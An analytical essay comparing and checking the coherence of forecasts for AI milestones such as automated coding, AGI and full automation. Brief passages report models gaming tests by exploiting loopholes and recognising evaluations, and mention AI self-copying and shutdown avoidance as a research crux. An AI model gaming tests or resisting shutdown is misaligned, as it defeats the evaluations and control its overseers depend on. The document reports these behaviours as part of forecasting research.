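Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that he saw about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028, that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, these figures imply a 43% chance that it happens during 2028 if it hasn't happened before then (0.3 / 0.7). They also imply a median of around September 2028, assuming the probability rises steadily during that year.

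In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI gives a target rather than a forecast. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which doesn't mean it sees a 50% chance of success by then. A manager might choose a date with a 30% chance to keep a team working quickly, or one with a 90% chance to avoid disappointing investors. If OpenAI misses the target, nobody will be able to score that as a forecasting error.

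Many forecasts by executives have no probability attached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported the OpenAI chief executive's view and noted that rival AI billionaires expected it even sooner. Someone could "think" this with 55% or 95% confidence, so a reader who takes 2030 as a median is adding something that Altman didn't say. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, describe leaders of the main AI companies as expecting AGI within one to four years. That range also lacks a probability, and it combines the views of people who may define AGI differently.

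### Ninety-one per cent of staff

*The AI expectations gap*, from October 2026, reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought the chance was 55%, all of them could reasonably say they expected the discovery, and the share would be 100%.

The 52-percentage-point gap in the published shares is therefore equally consistent with a small or a large difference in belief. Suppose that everyone who expects the discovery gives it a 60% chance and everyone else gives it 40%. The average probability is then 58% among staff and 48% among adults, a difference of ten points. If those probabilities are 95% and 5% instead, the averages are 87% and 40%.

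A large majority inside one company is also weaker evidence than it looks, because colleagues talk to each other and see the same demonstrations. The 91% shows that the expectation is common at Anthropic. To compare staff with other forecasters, the company would have to ask staff for a probability.

### Do insiders know better?

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, people at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought that major obstacles remained. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce the ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a doctoral student's work.

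The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Claude, an AI model, then read the transcripts and sorted participants by view for the comparison. The interviews are useful for learning why people hold their opinions, but not for estimating how common those opinions are.

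Company researchers said that first-hand experience had convinced them. One former employee described hearing arguments that progress would stop, then seeing them fail every couple of years. But early access to new models may not give insiders much of a head start. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before it was announced on 7 April. Six weeks of extra information shouldn't change a forecast for 2028 or 2030 very much. Knowing which experiments have failed, or how much computing power the company has ordered, may be more useful. The head start may also grow if companies keep models that can do AI research to themselves, as half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected.

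The same interviews contain good reasons for caution. Some company researchers said that firm believers in AI often leave academia to join the leading companies. If so, company staff would expect fast progress even if they had learned nothing at work. More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. This can matter even when employees who own shares are honest, because it's pleasant to believe that one's work is about to change the world.

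Academics have incentives too. Interviewees said that universities reward criticism, and that colleagues might treat someone who talks about AI rapidly improving itself as a crackpot. One company researcher said academics feared losing funding for such talk. So academics' caution isn't a neutral baseline for measuring the companies' bias. Inside information doesn't produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

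Kokotajlo and his colleagues give company researchers' predictions a little weight. In the April update, the AI Futures Project reasons that if nobody at an AI company thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers thinking it possible must be evidence for it. The logic is sound, but the effect is small if companies attract people who already believe this. Suppose there's a 95% chance of hearing such predictions if the automated coder is coming by 2029, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Hearing them should then raise a forecast of 50% to only 54%.

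The modellers and the AI company staff also rely on each other. The August model uses Anthropic's staff surveys to estimate uplift, and several of Field and colleagues' interviewees cited METR's time horizons as evidence of progress. One company researcher reasoned as the modellers do, guessing that a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. When a modeller and a company researcher both forecast 2028, they may be relying on the same data.

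Company staff are probably more reliable about how much work AI does for them now than about what it will do in 2028. Outsiders could check the claims about current work if companies measured it consistently. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies track how far AI is automating their research, in a standard format they could share. They expect individual companies to be reluctant because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

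## How much do the sources still disagree once they answer the same question?

Some of the disagreement disappears when forecasters consider the same event, but the widest gap remains. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI to match top experts at virtually all mental work by about November 2028. LEAP's experts put a similar achievement at 2050, and even that date is conditional on the achievement happening before 2100.

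### The milestones in order

From easiest to hardest, the milestones are roughly these:

1. An automated coder, which an AI company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. This is the AI Futures Project's milestone.
2. AI research without humans. METR's model gives a date for automating 99% of AI research and development, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gives probabilities for an AI system that builds its own successor.
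3. All non-physical work. LEAP's AGI belongs here, and so does what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. All tasks, including physical ones. This is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts survey.
5. All occupations, which the same survey calls full automation of labor (FAOL).

Each milestone more or less includes the one before it. AI can't do AI research unaided unless it can write the code, and AI research is non-physical work. But the order isn't certain. LEAP's definition of AGI lets a system fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If that tenth includes deciding what to investigate, LEAP's AGI could arrive before AI can do research without people. HLMI and FAOL may not be separate steps, since their definitions describe nearly the same achievement.

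The definitions also differ on cost, which complicates the order. LEAP allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, HLMI requires it to be cheaper, and the definition of top-expert-dominating AI sets no limit. An AI system that could do any office job for a million dollars an hour might therefore meet the definition Kokotajlo uses but not LEAP's.

Kokotajlo's and LEAP's versions of "all non-physical work" are close enough to compare, though it's hard to say whether his is harder to meet. His requires AI to match the best people, while LEAP's only requires it to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. But LEAP also requires a commercial product that succeeds in every occupation, and most of its panel has to agree that the product exists.

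*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 that comes close to HLMI. In it, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This is still a lower bar than HLMI, which covers every task.

The Metaculus and Kalshi questions have no clear place in the order. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests for general AI without being able to take over an AI company's coding, and Kalshi pays out on a company's announcement, whatever the system can do.

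### What each forecast assumes

AI Impacts asked about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. In August the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Metaculus users and Kalshi traders make no such assumption, so they have to allow for wars, new laws and the possibility that AGI never comes. All three assumptions tend to make a forecast earlier, so removing them would move the first three sources' dates later relative to those from Metaculus and Kalshi.

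Only LEAP's figures include enough information to remove the assumption. The experts give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2030 must be lower. If the probability rises linearly from zero at the time of the survey, it reaches about 7% by the end of 2030. Both results are approximate because they come from multiplying medians.

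The table below leaves out OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, which isn't a forecast, and the figures for Anthropic's staff, which are shares of people rather than probabilities. The chances by the end of 2030 are calculated from the published figures, except those for Karger's economists and Kalshi.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Assumption | Median date | Chance by end of 2030 |
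|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Unclear | Mid-2028 | Over 50% |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Unclear | Mid-2030 | Just over 50% |
| Automated coder | Halstead, August 2026 | Fastest feasible progress | Before 2030 | 64% |
| AI research without humans | Clark, May 2026 | None stated | About September 2028 | At least 60% |
| 99% of AI research | METR's model, 2026 | The model's trends hold | About 2032 | Under 50% |
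| All non-physical work | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Fastest feasible progress | About November 2028 | Over 50% |
| All non-physical work | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 (about 2057 without the assumption) | About 7% without the assumption |
| Most mental and physical tasks | Economists in Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026 | None | Not asked | 14% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | AI Impacts, December 2024 | No major disruption | 2042 | About 16% in the 2023 round |
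| All occupations (FAOL) | AI Impacts, December 2024 | None | 2098 | Under 10% in the 2023 round |
| Metaculus tests for general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | None | November 2030 | Just over 50% |
| A company announces AGI | Kalshi, June 2026 | None | Before 2029 | 73% |

### Which gaps shrink and which don't

Several gaps don't look like disagreements, because the forecasts are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder is 14 years before the date for HLMI, but coding is a small part of all human work, so one person could consistently hold both views. The same is true of the 12-year gap between the Metaculus date and the HLMI date. Forecasts for similar milestones are sometimes quite close. Economists gave 14% to a scenario near HLMI by 2030, and AI researchers gave HLMI about 16%, although the economists were asked which scenario a panel of experts would call the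 best match.

Accounting for the different definitions widens one gap. HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, so it should come later, but AI Impacts' date for HLMI is eight years earlier than LEAP's date for AGI. The gap is about 15 years if LEAP's date is adjusted for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. It may be larger today, because the AI Impacts answers are older and researchers' dates have been moving earlier.

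A possible reason is that LEAP spells out "every" occupation and "all sectors", which may remind people of the hard cases. AI Impacts' question about occupations seems to do the same, and it produced a much later date than either 2042 or 2050. If this explanation is right, the gap between those two dates shows little about whether AI researchers or LEAP's experts are more optimistic.

The gap between Kokotajlo and LEAP is much harder to explain. He gives at least a 50% chance by the end of 2030, while LEAP gives about 7%. His forecast assumes the fastest feasible progress, so a likely government slowdown could in principle explain the difference. But to bring 50% down to 7%, someone would have to be at least 86% sure of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past 2030. LEAP's majority vote also explains little of the gap, because even if the panel took two years to recognise AGI, Kokotajlo's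 median for the vote would still be late 2030.

Forecasts are easier to compare on a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey began, the longest tasks on which a model had reached that success rate took a human expert 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, models would reach eight hours in about February 2027 (calculated).

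Even when the task, success rate and measure are the same, the experts expect a wait about three years longer than Kokotajlo's doubling time implies. Some experts may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon, but most of the gap probably reflects different views of how fast AI is improving. The superforecasters are closer to Kokotajlo than the experts are.

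Kokotajlo's dates depend much less on the choice of milestone than most other people's do. He puts the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI perhaps half a year apart, while AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI and FAOL 56 years apart. The exact definition hardly matters if AI speeds up its own development, because the milestones then arrive in quick succession. Otherwise, each could arrive years after the last.

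### Checking RAND's review

Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. Language models drafted most of their review, so its claims are worth checking against the research it summarizes. Its main survey figures are right. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous round.

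The survey told respondents to ignore adoption when forecasting FAOL, but Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This mistake matters because it makes slow deployment look like the reason respondents forecast FAOL so much later than HLMI, when nobody knows the actual reason.

The review also says that framing effects within one definition can shift a date by 10 to 15 years. In the 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities shifted the HLMI date by 17 years. This small understatement makes the forecasts look slightly more robust than they are. The survey that the review calls "most recent" is also no longer the latest, since AI Impacts has published the December 2024 round.

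### Does AI research speed itself up?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think AI has already begun to speed up AI research noticeably. They expect the effect to grow as AI takes over more of the coding and then more of the decisions about what to try. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Research taste had looked like the part of the work that humans would keep longest. If the result also holds for open-ended research, an automated researcher could follow an automated coder quickly.

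Brendan Halstead, who works on the same model, has doubts partly because real AI research has more steps than the model includes, and some of them have to happen one after another. For example, faster coding doesn't shorten a three-month training run. To allow for this, he made a quarter of his simulations take at least six months to get from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He also thinks progress could slow if AI's judgement and its willingness to do what people want improve less quickly than its technical skill.

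Halstead's objections would delay the later milestones by months or a few years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 needs a stronger objection, perhaps that good research ideas become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, think progress before 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

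Better measurements may not end the disagreement, because people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about what they imply. This led METR to run a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, described in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions.

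### Does skill on benchmarks carry over to real work?

In April, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, though they accepted that it had flaws. By August they gave coding uplift the most weight, but they still based their dates partly on time horizons. Their best argument that test results carry over to real work, from the AI Futures Project's April update, is that coding agents became much more useful and popular as their measured time horizons grew. Companies presumably wouldn't keep paying for a tool that only did well on tests.

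The economist Daron Acemoglu is more sceptical. As Karger and colleagues summarize his 2024 paper, he concluded that most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value, couldn't yet be automated reliably, or both. He estimated that realistic adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. AI agents have improved a lot since 2024, so his judgement about reliability needs updating. His more general point, that AI may be able to do part of a job without being able to do all of it, still applies.

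Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems excelled at hard questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so their scores could overstate their abilities.

But an exaggerated score wouldn't by itself delay the milestones by decades. Suppose real projects are so much messier than METR's tasks that an automated coder needs a time horizon ten times as long as Kokotajlo thinks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, reaching that longer horizon would take an extra 13 months (calculated). A sceptic defending a date of 2050 on these grounds has to argue that some part of real work doesn't improve with the test scores, or that the doublings will soon slow down.

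### How fast does use spread?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. That would require employers to adopt AI very quickly. The best evidence for his view is that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Most of them already had a phone or a computer, so they could start without buying new equipment.

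Economists mostly expect slower change. In Karger and colleagues' survey, many compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to show up in productivity figures. Firms had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Figures on weekly use don't refute this argument, because they include people who use chatbots for minor tasks such as finding a recipe.

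Two surveys asked what share of US work hours people would spend using generative AI in 2030. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues said about 10%, while LEAP's median expert said 18%. Both figures are several times the 2024 estimate of 3.35%. The economists think adoption depends heavily on what AI can do, and they expect 24% if AI progress is rapid.

Adoption speed matters much more for forecasts of growth and jobs than for most of the milestones in the table. For example, an AI company can have an automated coder before any other firm has bought one.

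### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

In a 2025 analysis of why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested that claim and found the opposite.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it (calculated). The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, but correcting for experience and region made little difference to the main results.

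Participants first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming a particular scenario came true. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. AI experts gave similar answers. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a 5% to 20% chance, compared with 7% to 20% for the economists. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13% on average, and the public gave it 18%.

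The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth, averaged over the five years before the date given.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

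These medians are all far below the explosive growth that some theorists consider possible. Trammell and Korinek (2023), for example, review models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in months or even days, but the economists seem to think that even this would make the economy grow only about a percentage point faster.

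An example with two invented economists shows how to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Iris gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Jon gives it a 20% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. Overall, Iris expects growth of 2.1% and Jon 3.2%. Adopting Jon's probability of rapid progress would raise Iris's forecast by only 0.1 percentage points, while adopting his growth figures instead would raise it by a full point, so they disagree almost entirely about what AI will do to the economy.

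Karger and colleagues apply the same idea to all the economists, measuring spread by variance. For growth to 2030, disagreement about the economy within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounted for 0.3%. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the figures were 39.7% and 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. In LEAP's early surveys, by contrast, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation to disagreement.

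Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave slow progress a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect AI to affect growth much by 2030. If they expected rapid progress to add 20 percentage points to growth, even small differences in the probability they gave it would change their forecasts a lot.

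The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues merged slow and moderate progress into one category for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely doesn't count towards the 0.3%. This probably isn't a serious problem, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Moving from a 60% to a 17% chance of slow progress would change expected growth by about a quarter of a point, while the typical disagreement within a scenario, measured as a standard deviation, was 0.6 points (both calculated).

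Another limitation, which Karger and colleagues discuss, is that two people may both accept "rapid progress" but imagine different things, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots or excellent versions of both. Their growth forecasts would then differ because of their views about AI, but the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Participants' written explanations suggest that most people who departed from the scenarios assumed faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

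Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate. Hardly anyone in the survey seems to have considered rapid progress nearly certain, and the analysts capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate. People like Kokotajlo differ from most economists about how capable AI will be in 2030, and probably also about what such AI would do. The survey shows that agreeing about AI's abilities wouldn't bring economists' growth forecasts much closer together, but it doesn't explain why Kokotajlo and LEAP's experts give such different dates for those abilities.

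### An attempt to talk it through

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss and try to resolve their disagreement about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes the eight-week project, in which 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

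The two groups' forecasts hardly changed during their discussions. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the discussions hadn't caused the changes in their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The groups' long-run forecasts agreed on one milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Those attitudes would also make someone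 doubt an explosive speed-up in AI research, although the project wasn't about that question.

Participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would bring them into agreement, because if they could, they would probably disagree less already. Another highly informative event for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

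## Do the forecasts obey the rules of probability?

Most of the forecasts pass the tests that can be run on their published figures. The clearest failure is the pair of Kalshi prices from March 2026 that implied an AGI announcement was less likely by the later of two deadlines than by the earlier one, though the two prices may come from trades made at different times. Other apparent violations mostly come from how questions were worded or answers were summarized, so the forecasters themselves may be coherent.

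### Later dates and the chance of "never"

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found a few people who seemed to break the rule that a probability can't fall as the date gets later. In May 2024, the researchers asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. About half of the respondents gave a probability for each of the years 2024, 2034 and 2100.

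Before analysing the forecasts, Dreksler and colleagues removed those in which the probability fell over time. In this half of the survey, 269 researchers and 385 members of the public answered a follow-up question, but the published forecasts cover only 265 and 368. This suggests that 4 researchers (1.5%) and 17 members of the public (4.4%) had their forecasts removed, though some of these people may have left an answer blank. Removing them made little difference. Even if all 17 had given 0% for 2100, including them would have lowered the public's average for that year only from 58% to 55% (calculated).

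Dreksler and colleagues call falling probabilities logically incoherent, which may be too harsh. They asked how likely it is that such a system "will exist in" a given year, not by that year. Someone who thinks governments might ban these systems, or that civilisation might collapse, could consistently give 40% for 2034 and 30% for 2100.

All respondents also gave the chance that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. This allows a second check, because the chances of "by 2100" and "never" can't add up to more than 100%. Both groups' averages stay within that limit. The researchers' averages were 61% and 29%, which leaves 10% for dates after 2100, and the public's were 58% and 37%, which leaves 5%.

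The other half of the respondents had to name the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median member of the public gave "never" a 25% chance, which means the chance could never reach 90%, but this format still required a year for it. So if people's doubts were similar in both formats, at least half of the public contradicted themselves in this one, because it gave them no way to answer consistently. Some may have tried to express "never" by typing a very distant year, but Dreksler and colleagues removed any year from 9999 onwards.

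The fitted curves fail the same check by a wide margin. On average, the public's curves reach 80% by 2200, and adding the 37% for "never" gives a calculated total of 117%. The researchers' calculated total is 111%. Averaging can't have caused this, because if each person's two figures added up to 100% or less, the averages would too. At least part of the excess comes from the fitting, because Dreksler and colleagues used only the dated forecasts and not the answers about "never". The far end of these curves is therefore a poor guide to what people believe.

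The forecasts pass one test that compares a harder milestone with an easier one. Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the researchers about AI systems that can suffer. Suffering requires subjective experience, so AI systems that can suffer can't be more likely than AI systems that have subjective experience. The researchers' average for 2100 was 41%, below the 61% for subjective experience.

### Would rapid progress by 2030 mean AGI?

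LEAP's figures look worse at first. The experts gave the rapid scenario in 2030 an average probability of 23%, but their medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If rapid progress required AGI, then AGI by the end of 2030 would have to be at least as likely as rapid progress by that date. A straight-line estimate puts the experts' chance of AGI by then at only about 7%.

The rapid scenario doesn't strictly require AGI as LEAP defines it. An AI that outcompetes every software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and finds cancer cures might still negotiate less well than a good human negotiator, cost too much or not be for sale. Votes for "rapid" also cover futures that fall somewhat short of the description.

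But it's hard to imagine a world with such an AI in 2030 and no AGI by 2039. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks it would make AGI by 2039 90% likely. The rapid scenario alone then gives AGI by 2039 a 21% chance, so a forecast of 20% leaves no room for AGI to arrive after slower progress up to 2030. If 23% really were the experts' probability of rapid progress, the two forecasts would be hard to reconcile.

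The 23% figure for rapid progress is probably consistent with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, because it is a share of votes. It corresponds to a 16% chance of rapid progress if experts expect 10% of their colleagues to vote the wrong way, and to about 6% if they expect 19% to do so (calculated). Both chances are below 20%.

The comparison is also confusing because the 23% is a mean, while the AGI figures are medians. If eight out of ten panelists said 10% and the other two said 75%, the mean would be 23% and the median 10%. Murphy and colleagues had a good reason to use means for the scenarios. Each person's three answers add up to 100%, so the means do too, but the medians may not. If three panelists divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60, the medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 70%.

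The time between the surveys doesn't help explain the tension. Panelists answered the scenario question in summer 2025 and the AGI question in spring 2026. In between, they raised their forecasts of AI's impact, so one would expect their probability of AGI to have risen too. Some experts joined or left, but nothing suggests that the newcomers were much more sceptical.

So the two figures don't show that LEAP's experts are incoherent. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. Comparing each panelist's answer with the same person's AGI date would be a much better test, because it would avoid the problems with means and different waves.

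Wave 8 contains a more puzzling pair of answers about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and panelists forecast both how long it would be by the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours. The doubling times below are calculated from each group's median answers, assuming the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the year named.

| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours | Implied doubling time from 2027 |
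|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

If the experts' growth rate for 2026 continued, the horizon would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' date is 2030, which would require each doubling to take almost five times as long from the start of 2027. This doesn't break any rule of probability, since a forecaster could expect progress to slow down or METR to run out of long tasks. But there is no obvious reason for growth to slow so sharply then. More likely, many people answered one question by extending the recent trend and the other by picking a year that felt reasonable.

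### Six years of progress in two

Conditional forecasts allow another test. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor within some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023 (METR, 2025). Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

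Forecasters also answered on the assumption that AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The figures are medians.

| Group | Overall chance | Chance if AI beats researchers on month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 superforecasters | 8% | 18% |
| 8 experts | 20% | 20.5% |

Take one superforecaster who gives exactly 8% and 18%. Let c be the chance she gives to AI beating researchers on such projects, and x the chance of the acceleration if it doesn't. The rule for conditional forecasts requires

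8% = 18% × c + x × (1 − c).

Because x can't be negative, c can be at most 8/18, or 44%, and it is that high only if the acceleration is impossible without such AI. If she gives the acceleration a 3% chance without such AI, c has to be 33%, and if she gives it 5%, c has to be 23% (all calculated). Anyone with these two forecasts therefore thinks that AI probably won't beat researchers on month-long projects in time.

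Forecasts of 20% and 20.5% from one expert are stranger, because the condition makes almost no difference. Either he already considers such AI nearly certain, or he thinks the acceleration is almost as likely without it. If he gives such AI a 50% chance, for example, x would have to be 19.5%. That would be odd for someone who expects AI researchers to cause the acceleration.

Another condition changed the experts' forecasts much more. They thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Someone who gives the acceleration a 20% chance overall, and more than 50% if the panel agrees, must give the panel's agreement less than a 40% chance (calculated).

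By contrast, neither group changed its forecasts much when assuming that AI would beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. METR attributes this to many participants already expecting it by 2027. That reason is coherent, because if an event has a 90% chance of happening, learning that it has happened can raise an 8% forecast of another event to at most 8.9% (8/0.9).

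The pilot also covered extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' medians for these were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were above 18%. If a forecaster gives the acceleration an 8% chance and an extreme event a 0.5% chance, the event can be at most about 6% likely after an acceleration (0.5/8). To be consistent, the superforecasters must therefore think that even very fast AI progress would probably leave the world's energy use within its normal range.

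However, the two groups may have imagined different kinds of acceleration. The experts mostly took it to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. So the two groups could give very different conditional forecasts even if each was coherent.

### Coherent people, incoherent medians

The 44% limit applies to a single person who gave both forecasts, but not to the superforecasters' median, as the invented group of three below shows. For simplicity, all three think the acceleration can't happen without AI that beats researchers on month-long projects.

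| Invented forecaster | Chance of such AI | Chance of acceleration if it exists | Overall chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Lena | 90% | 18% | 16% |
| Max | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Median | 80% | 18% | 8% |

Each person's first two figures multiply to give the third, so all three people's forecasts are coherent. The medians aren't, since 80% of 18% is 14%, not 8%. This happens because the medians come from different people. Kim supplies the first and last, and Lena supplies the middle one. This group has the same two medians as the real superforecasters, but its median chance of such AI is 80%, far above 44%. METR warns that some of the pilot's group figures are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differ by orders of magnitude.

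Medians do preserve order, though. If everyone in a group thinks a harder milestone is no more likely than an easier one, the group's median probability for the harder milestone can't be higher. This is because at least half of the members give the easier milestone its median probability or less, and those same people can't give the harder one more than that. The same argument applies to the probability of reaching a milestone by an earlier or later date. So if a group's medians are higher for a harder milestone than for an easier one, or fall as the date gets later, at least one member must be incoherent.

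This holds only when the same people answer both questions, so it can't be used to test HLMI against FAOL, which AI Impacts asked different respondents about. It also applies only to whether one median is larger than another, not to sums or products of medians, such as the estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### When should a forecast move?

Coherence also restricts how forecasts change. Suppose Nora gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035. If she expects to say 40% next year, she already thinks 30% is too low, so she should say 40% now. She can still expect to change her mind. For example, there might be a one-in-three chance that news raises her forecast to 60% and a two-in-three chance that it lowers it to 15%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 30%.

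Median dates, by contrast, move later as time passes without the milestone arriving. Suppose that, at the start of 2026, a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't already arrived. The median date is mid-2039. If the milestone still hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, and nothing else has changed, the median is mid-2043.

The probability for a fixed date has no such predictable drift. This forecaster starts with a 51% chance that the milestone arrives by the start of 2040. Four years without the milestone would lower that probability to 40%, but there is a 19% chance that it arrives in those years, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 51% (0.19 × 100% + 0.81 × 40%).

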